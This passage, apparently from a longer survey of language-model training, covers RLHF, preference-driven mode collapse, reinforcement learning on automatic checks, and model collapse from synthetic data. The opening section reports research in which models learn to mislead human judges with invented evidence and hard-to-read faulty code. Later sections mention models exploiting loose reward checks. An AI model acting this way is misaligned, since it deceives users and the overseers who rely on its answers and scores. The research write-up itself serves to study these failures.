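A model could also learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with models of about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because student judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

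The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers in up to three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs in up to ten minutes each. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but judges accepted their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often judges accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
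|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the student judges wrote. They spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so reduced effort was not why they missed the faults.

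In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model in training did not have the information needed to work out the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

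The researchers repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers cut long texts during training. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time cannot check a long text. This fairly describes their own judges, since a 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes to read. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly warns that annotators in general may judge by superficial features when under time pressure, and recommends letting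 them answer that they are unsure.

The human judges had the passages, and the trained models misled them more often. But the reading experiments show what happens when neither the model nor its reward model can tell which answer is right, and conditions in ordinary preference training are not usually that bad. The programming result has held up better, because the same fault cut off only about a third of the problems. But nobody has repeated the programming experiment with the fault repaired, and its reward came from a weak automatic test rather than a preference. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

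### Gains in accuracy and usefulness

The repaired experiment is also evidence that preference feedback can make a model more accurate. The rise to 72 per cent came from a general reward model trained on people's votes, without anyone marking the training answers right or wrong. Part of the gain may have come from learning to use the reasoning step, but the model needed the passages to make the gain.

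A reward model can reduce flattery even if it sometimes gives flattering answers higher scores. Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers to each and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The selected answers were more truthful on average than the model's usual ones. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected answers still agreed with the user, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge chose them.

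Preference training also made models much more useful to their users. In the 2022 InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had been trained on the same kind of preferences that the contractors used to judge it, so this is evidence that it did what they wanted, not that it was more accurate. Training Olmo 3 on preference pairs also raised its average score on benchmarks with objective answers.

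### A narrower range of answers

Models' answers can also become less varied, which researchers call mode collapse. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On their scale, identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers used a river and a smaller group used a weaver.

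Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that part of this similarity comes from the question. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions.

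In a later test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of metaphors for time included a river. The other answers were more varied than the original study suggested, with comparisons to a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

These studies tested finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training made the answers alike. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes of similarity between models. Liu provided better evidence about preference training by comparing the stages, and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). After the later training, the answers to 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. That may be an improvement for questions about common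 misconceptions, if the shared meaning is correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

The same paper describes a likely mechanism. Annotators tend to prefer answers that a base model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. In theory, variety among equally good answers would survive RLHF if they all had the same score, but a taste for the typical makes their scores unequal. If the reward model adds a bonus of a × log(reference probability) to otherwise equal scores, then

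new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + a/β).

With a = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in half of its answers and to each of five other things in a tenth. Cubing these proportions gives weights of 0.125 for the river and 0.001 for each alternative, so the river's share rises to 96 per cent. Adding more annotators with the same taste would not prevent this, because the reward model would only learn the bonus more accurately.

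This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to a third. It can remove random mistakes on a chess position or a factual question, but when the request is for a metaphor, it removes answers that were just as good.

Preference training seems to change what a model writes by default more than what it is able to write, so other answers are often still available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called verbalised sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

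After instruction tuning, a model's outputs can be less varied and still show the greater novelty that Davydov and colleagues found. Asked for fifty metaphors, a base model might produce fifty different ones, each close to something in the corpus, while a tuned model might use a river every time but describe it in detail that no training passage contains. Someone who asks once could then get a more original metaphor from the tuned model, even though a thousand people asking would get fewer different ones.

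## Training on automatic checks instead of human judgement

Preference training seems mainly to change a model's habits. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces people's preferences with an automatic check.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The best-known early example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model saw no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage. It received questions and an instruction to reason first and then answer. Training repeated four steps:

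1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, sampling at random so that the answers differed.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A separate rule rewarded the required layout.
3. The software compared each answer's reward with the average for the group of 16.
4. Training raised the probability of the above-average answers, token by token, and lowered the probability of the others.

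The strength of the push is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers pass. Ignoring the layout reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, only about 15 per cent of groups will contain at least one correct answer.

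The check covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number earns full reward. The reward also doesn't show which reasoning steps helped. Over many groups, habits that occur more often in correct answers become more common. As in RLHF, a penalty limited how far the model could drift from a reference model, but the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 training steps, so the drift could add up.

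During training, R1-Zero began to write longer answers, recheck its work and try other approaches. After 10,400 steps, its average score on AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the public model, R1, the developers added reasoning examples that people had edited, and later some preference feedback.

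### What pass@k measures

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k = 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. If training raises p from 1 to 90 per cent, a user who makes one attempt sees an enormous improvement, but pass@256 only rises from 92 to 100 per cent.

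*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The table shows one run on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
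|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much better on a single attempt, but the base model solved slightly more problems with 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model given many attempts solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and on programming tasks and questions about images. They concluded that the training makes models find correct answers more efficiently without giving them new ways to reason.

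Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

Lucky guesses could also explain the base models' success at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The trained model had one for 4 of the 6 AIME problems. These samples are small, but the programming results agreed,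 and guessing almost never produces a program that passes a full set of tests.

The experiments are good evidence that these training runs narrowed the range of problems the models could solve in a few hundred attempts, but weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability in a useful sense. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts. A person who asks only once, or who can't pick the right answer out of 256, gets little from a high pass@256.

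They also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by the stronger R1. It solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k, which suggests that a model can still learn new ways to reason from a teacher. Ordinary training on checks provides no teacher. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the model trains only on answers it samples itself.

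### Longer runs and larger models

*ProRL* (2025) replies that the runs were too short, and that with more training the trained model overtakes its base. The run in the table was indeed short, using about 460,000 sampled answers, whereas R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the R1-Zero approach with a trillion-parameter base model. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems it had previously failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. The model scored 84.2 per cent on AIME 2026 after the first stage and 92.5 per cent after the second. A model a tenth of the size, trained the same way, improved more slowly and ended its first stage well behind the larger one.

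This result shows that training on checks doesn't have to narrow a model from the start. However, it comes from one family of models, and the researchers tracked pass@1024 only early in training. They attribute the early gains to abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, and call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound", but their experiment doesn't test that limit. To test it, they would have to remove a mathematical idea from the pretraining corpus and see whether training on checks could bring it back.

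A falling average can also hide real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked 976 problems individually while training a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Number of problems | Changed by the end of training | Changed, with at least 5 correct answers on the successful side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model failed all 256 attempts | 265 | 38 became solvable | 3 |
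| Base model succeeded at least once | 711 | 152 were lost | 32 |

The last column matters because a single correct answer in 256 may be luck. If training had changed nothing, one success would be as likely before it as after it. Five successes on one side and none on the other would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for gains. The same problem affects tests such as *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which uses only problems that the base model failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the base model should be sampled again for comparison.

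Chen and colleagues think the losses come from training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100 per cent. More training on such a problem can make the correct answer more reliable, but it can also make the model less likely to try other approaches. The researchers therefore trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed. Their method gives every wrong answer a negative reward, so the model learns to avoid what it tried even when it has no correct answer for comparison. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, or from 16 to 19 problems out of 30. This is a small gain from a single run, but it suggests that at least some of the narrowing depends on how developers use the checks.

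### Does every gain have a price?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues on mathematical grounds that such trade-offs are unavoidable. The argument has three steps.

1. A model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training on checks changes only how often it uses each one.
2. Each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems.
3. The probabilities of the strategies add up to 1, so using one more often means using another less, and the problems that depend on the other become harder to solve.

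The conclusion follows from the premises, and the example with two problems is its simplest case. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the second premise fails and the trade-off disappears. The first premise is harder to accept because it assumes that training never improves or creates a strategy, which is most of what the dispute is about. Liu makes no claim about any particular model beyond what published results show.

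*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that strategies stay fixed. The chance of getting every step of a solution right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02 per cent. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the solution 36 per cent of the time. The training has only sharpened steps the model could already perform, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

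### Controlled tasks

Researchers rarely know which skills a pretrained model already has, but they can control this better with artificial tasks. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions whose structure was new to them. They remained weak on some structures, especially those with most of the computation in the right-hand branch.

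*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two models. One had learned the separate skills needed for a task, and the other had memorised examples of the combined task. The first model's lead over its starting version widened as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew, which suggests that it had learned to combine the skills in new ways. The second model only became more reliable, and its starting version caught up by k = 32. According to this experiment, reinforcement learning can teach new combinations or only improve reliability, depending on what the model already knows.

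Models that learn skills separately can still fail to use them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate operations on data structures did not teach models to combine them, and that models needed practice on the combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on mathematical skills they had practised individually, but usually failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new strategy.

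With these designs, researchers can show that a combination was absent from the practice problems, which is hard to do for ordinary mathematics. The tasks are too narrow, though, to show how often training produces new methods in a large model. The 2026 proofs show that current systems can find new combinations of ideas on open problems. But the developers have not released the base models, so outsiders cannot sample them a thousand times to see what the later training added.

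### Rewards from a coin toss

Some models improve even when the reward is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, most of the gain must have come from something already in the model or from the way it was tested. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

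One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards push Qwen towards recalling memorised answers. Part of the gain may also come from the model getting used to the official chat format rather than improving at maths. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that this format sharply lowered the base model's score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the cause, because the problems it used for training were not among Qwen's listed sources. It points instead to the training method's limits on each update, which can make a model's answers less varied even when the rewards are uninformative.

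Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems so that models could not rely on memorized answers. They tested correct and random rewards on versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. For versions from early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. For later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones did not. For versions saved after midtraining had begun, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too.

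In their most careful comparison, two saved versions of a model learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier version, from the end of pretraining, scored 2.5 per cent at the start, and the later one, from just after midtraining began, scored 13.5 per cent. Over 16 runs on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 percentage points and the later one 13.7. Their best runs ended at 14 and 57 per cent respectively. How much a model can gain therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on the reward.

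The averages across runs are a fairer measure than the best runs, and they are far smaller. Picking out the best runs requires marking the answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test with Qwen, so the experiments don't show that correct rewards are useless. They show that researchers need a control with random rewards before they can conclude from a higher score that a model learned from the checks.

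### Models that set their own problems

Developers can also remove human-written questions and answer keys from this stage. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model sets itself problems about short computer programs and then solves them. It writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that break safety rules, give different results each time or don't run. The model may then have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from examples.

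Researchers call this self-play because it resembles how AlphaZero learned board games, but AlphaZero depended on people much less because it needed no corpus. The rules of the game determined which moves were legal and who had won, and AlphaZero's opponent improved as it did, so the games kept getting harder. Even random play gave it something to learn from, since a game of Go has a winner even when both sides play badly.

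A language model that started with random weights would almost never earn a reward to learn from. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is about 1 in 10¹⁰². Yue and colleagues make the same contrast with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that did learn from random weights. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough to earn some reward, but it also steers the search towards answers that resemble the pretraining text.

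A program can also have a definite output without posing a problem worth solving. In Go, the only aim is to win, so practice at winning is always relevant. A model that practises on programs it invents could become very good at the kinds of puzzle it tends to write, but researchers would still have to test whether that improves its performance on other tasks.

### What people still supply

Only the last stage of R1-Zero's training taught it to reason without demonstrations. Its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this is why it could produce plausible solutions for the last stage to select from. They also found that some of the web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have been indirectly exposed to worked reasoning from a stronger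 system.

People also chose the problems. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, each with a known answer. It left out proofs because they were hard to check. Proof checkers such as Lean now make it possible to check proofs when someone can state the theorem formally. Difficulty also matters. Tang and colleagues found that their model could solve about two thirds of a natural collection of problems within 4,000 tokens, and that too much practice on easy problems wasted computing and slowed learning.

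Finally, someone has to build the checker, and models exploit its gaps. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a loose rule about layout let a model add endless garbled text after its answer. They fixed this by rewarding only responses that ended properly. For harder questions, where a correct answer can take many forms, they replaced the matching rules with another language model that compared each response with the reference answer. This makes more questions usable, but the judge can make mistakes that a simple rule would not.

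Many fields have no quick, automatic way to check an answer. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example. For such tasks they relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training led R1 to exploit the reward model. Legal advice and historical interpretation are similar, since a program can check a citation but not whether the argument is good. In medicine and public policy, results eventually show whether a decision worked, but they may take years and involve real people, so a model cannot try 16 treatments on the same patient and keep the ones that worked.

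## Training on text written by models

Where no automatic check exists, developers still need text to train on, and models can write it far faster than people can. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that Google's models alone were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025. That figure includes what people typed, and most of the text never reaches the web. Even so, *Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that Pew found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch. Future models will therefore learn partly from text written by earlier ones, which could make them worse or reduce their need for new human writing.

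### Variance that shrinks with every copy

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train, generation after generation, on text written by models. The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. A program draws n numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and fits a new normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It then draws n new numbers from the fitted distribution and repeats the process.

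The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the variance of the distribution that the sample came from. After k rounds,

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k.

With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original. With a million numbers per round, it would fall by only 0.01 per cent over 100 rounds.

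Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally use this correction in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) and prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves only 75 per cent of the original. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average constant, while the median run with n = 100 has about 36 per cent of its original variance after 100 rounds.

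Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that only copies word frequencies. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about an 84 per cent chance of disappearing within ten rounds. The chance is 18 per cent for a word that occurs ten times and about one in 30 million for one that occurs a hundred times. A lost word never comes back. The same process would remove monofacts first, because they occur only once.

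### Language models trained on their own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of training models on text generated by earlier models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then used it to generate the next 64 tokens after each block of 64. They trained the next model on the resulting dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process.

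The paper measures performance by perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of options. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later models were trained without any of the original articles, they became worse at predicting real ones. The paper describes this decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means a rise from 20 to 28, although it elsewhere gives the first model's score as 34. When each round included a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

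Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with something about translation into more than 100 languages. Generating text by searching for highly likely continuations, instead of sampling at random, probably sped up the narrowing.

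### Adding text instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues asked what happens when model-written text is added to the earlier text instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the experiment's "real" data came from models. Each new model then wrote another dataset of the same size.

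When each new dataset replaced the previous one, the loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the datasets accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Having more data explained only part of this difference. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when they were trained on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by the latest model.

For linear regression, which fits a simple relationship to noisy data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded. Let E be the first model's error. If data are replaced, every round adds another E, so the error after n rounds is n × E. If data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when they arrive, and their effect on the squared error is 1/i²:

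error after n rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × E.

| What each model trains on | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of data from the latest model | 10 E | 100 E |
| A growing amount of data, all from the latest model | 2.9 E | 5.2 E |
| All the data so far, including the original | 1.55 E | 1.63 E |

A model whose error is 64 per cent above the first model's still performs worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

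### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, who worked on that study, also led a review of the dispute, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). The review found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some count any loss of performance as collapse, some require error that grows without limit, and others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

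Even the example with the normal distribution involves two different failures. The variance shrinks to zero, and the mean wanders, which makes the distance from the original distribution grow without limit. With n = 100 and the corrected variance, the mean typically moves by about one original standard deviation in 100 rounds. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted in December 2025 that researchers still had no general definition of collapse.

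Accumulation is much closer to real practice than replacement. Old web text remains available when a new model appears, and developers keep and share their corpora. For example, about 70 per cent of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from a collection that NVIDIA had already released. Developers usually train on only a selection of the accumulated text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilise in that case too, though nobody had proved it.

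When models are trained on text written by models, researchers expect average performance to hold up but some rare material to disappear, and they do not know how much. Average loss is a poor test for this because a model can forget a minority dialect or an obscure disease with almost no effect on its average loss.

### What a filter adds

Developers also select synthetic text before training on it, a step that the simple experiments leave out. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly. A second model that imitates all of its answers will also be right about 60 per cent of the time. But if a checker accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about 93 per cent of the accepted answers will be correct.

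When a model improves by training on generated text that has been checked, the improvement comes from the checker's verdicts, which contain information that the generator lacked. A laboratory test provides new information about the world. A program that checks arithmetic adds no facts about the world, but it calculates more reliably than the generator. Consistent with this, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) found in *Will we run out of data?* that synthetic data was most promising in mathematics, programming and games, and were less sure about ordinary prose.

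Filtering can also reduce variety. If a model rarely solves hard problems, a set of its verified solutions will consist mostly of solutions to easy ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from November, describes leaving most synthetic text unchecked to preserve variety. Nobody compared the mathematical solutions with reference answers or ran the code. About 10 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic, and each model trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens. This counts against the idea that synthetic text must be checked to be useful. One possible explanation is that scattered errors do less harm than consistent ones, as Krestnikov's experiments suggested.

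Much synthetic text is based on documents written by people. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. The largest model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article. The training data mixes these rewrites with the originals, which gives the model being trained more ways to learn the same content.

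*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models pretrained entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. At each size, they scored highest on a test of factual accuracy, despite training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than the models they were compared with. But when asked about people and things outside those articles, one of the models declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but it shows that the synthetic text had not supplied the facts missing from the articles. The models that generated this text had presumably learned from far more human text than 50,000 articles.

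### Copying a stronger model

Some of the gains from synthetic text come from distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's output to train smaller models to reason. The teacher does not learn from the student's output, so errors do not build up in a feedback loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another mathematically. In these networks, a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing, provided that the data come from a stable source.

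Distillation is weak evidence that models can keep improving on their own output. It can bring many models closer to the best one, but the best one has no stronger teacher. To improve it, developers need something else, such as a checker, new observations, more computing power or more human text.

### How much human text is left

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (Fortune, 2024). They later revised the forecast, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the same text. The revised estimate starts from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion.

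Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, assumed that 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having three to five times as much text. It estimates the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and about 330 trillion in 2028. The median forecast was that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

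Published training runs in 2026 are well below that trend. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes runs of just over 30 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. Even the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen 3 are only 12 per cent of the estimated stock. The leading commercial laboratories may have used more, but they do not publish their figures. The 2022 forecast gave too early a date, and it is too soon to judge the forecast for 2028.

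Shortages have instead appeared in particular kinds of text. Laguna's developers found that they were repeating their best material too often, so they filtered web pages less strictly and added rephrased text. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese made up the same share of the usable stock of text, it would amount to about 4 trillion tokens, less than the whole Olmo 3 corpus. AI companies have also been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, as AGI-Signal reports in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026). They would have little reason to do so if synthetic text could fully replace human writing.

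Repeating text can make up for some of the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeating data or adding computer code could compensate for having up to 75 per cent less text. Each further pass through the text teaches the model less, and developers typically make one to four passes. Under the forecast's upper assumption, 10 trillion good tokens could be as useful as 50 trillion. Repetition also increases memorisation, and it cannot teach a model facts that are missing from the text.

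Paying people to write new text on this scale would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks hold a few quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and, by the same forecast, delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

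### Fewer questions in public

People may also be writing less of the text that models learn from. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 new questions a month on the website Stack Overflow. Two years after ChatGPT's launch they posted fewer than 50,000, according to ifanr's *AI正在吃光互联网* (2026). The higher figure dates from the site's peak in 2014, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole decline.

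The same article describes better evidence from a study of 24,304 active contributors in the 17 months after the launch. Contributions fell by about 35 per cent, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9 to 25.7 per cent. The most skilled and respected contributors were more likely to leave. A comparison over time cannot rule out other causes, but the timing fits a move to chatbots.

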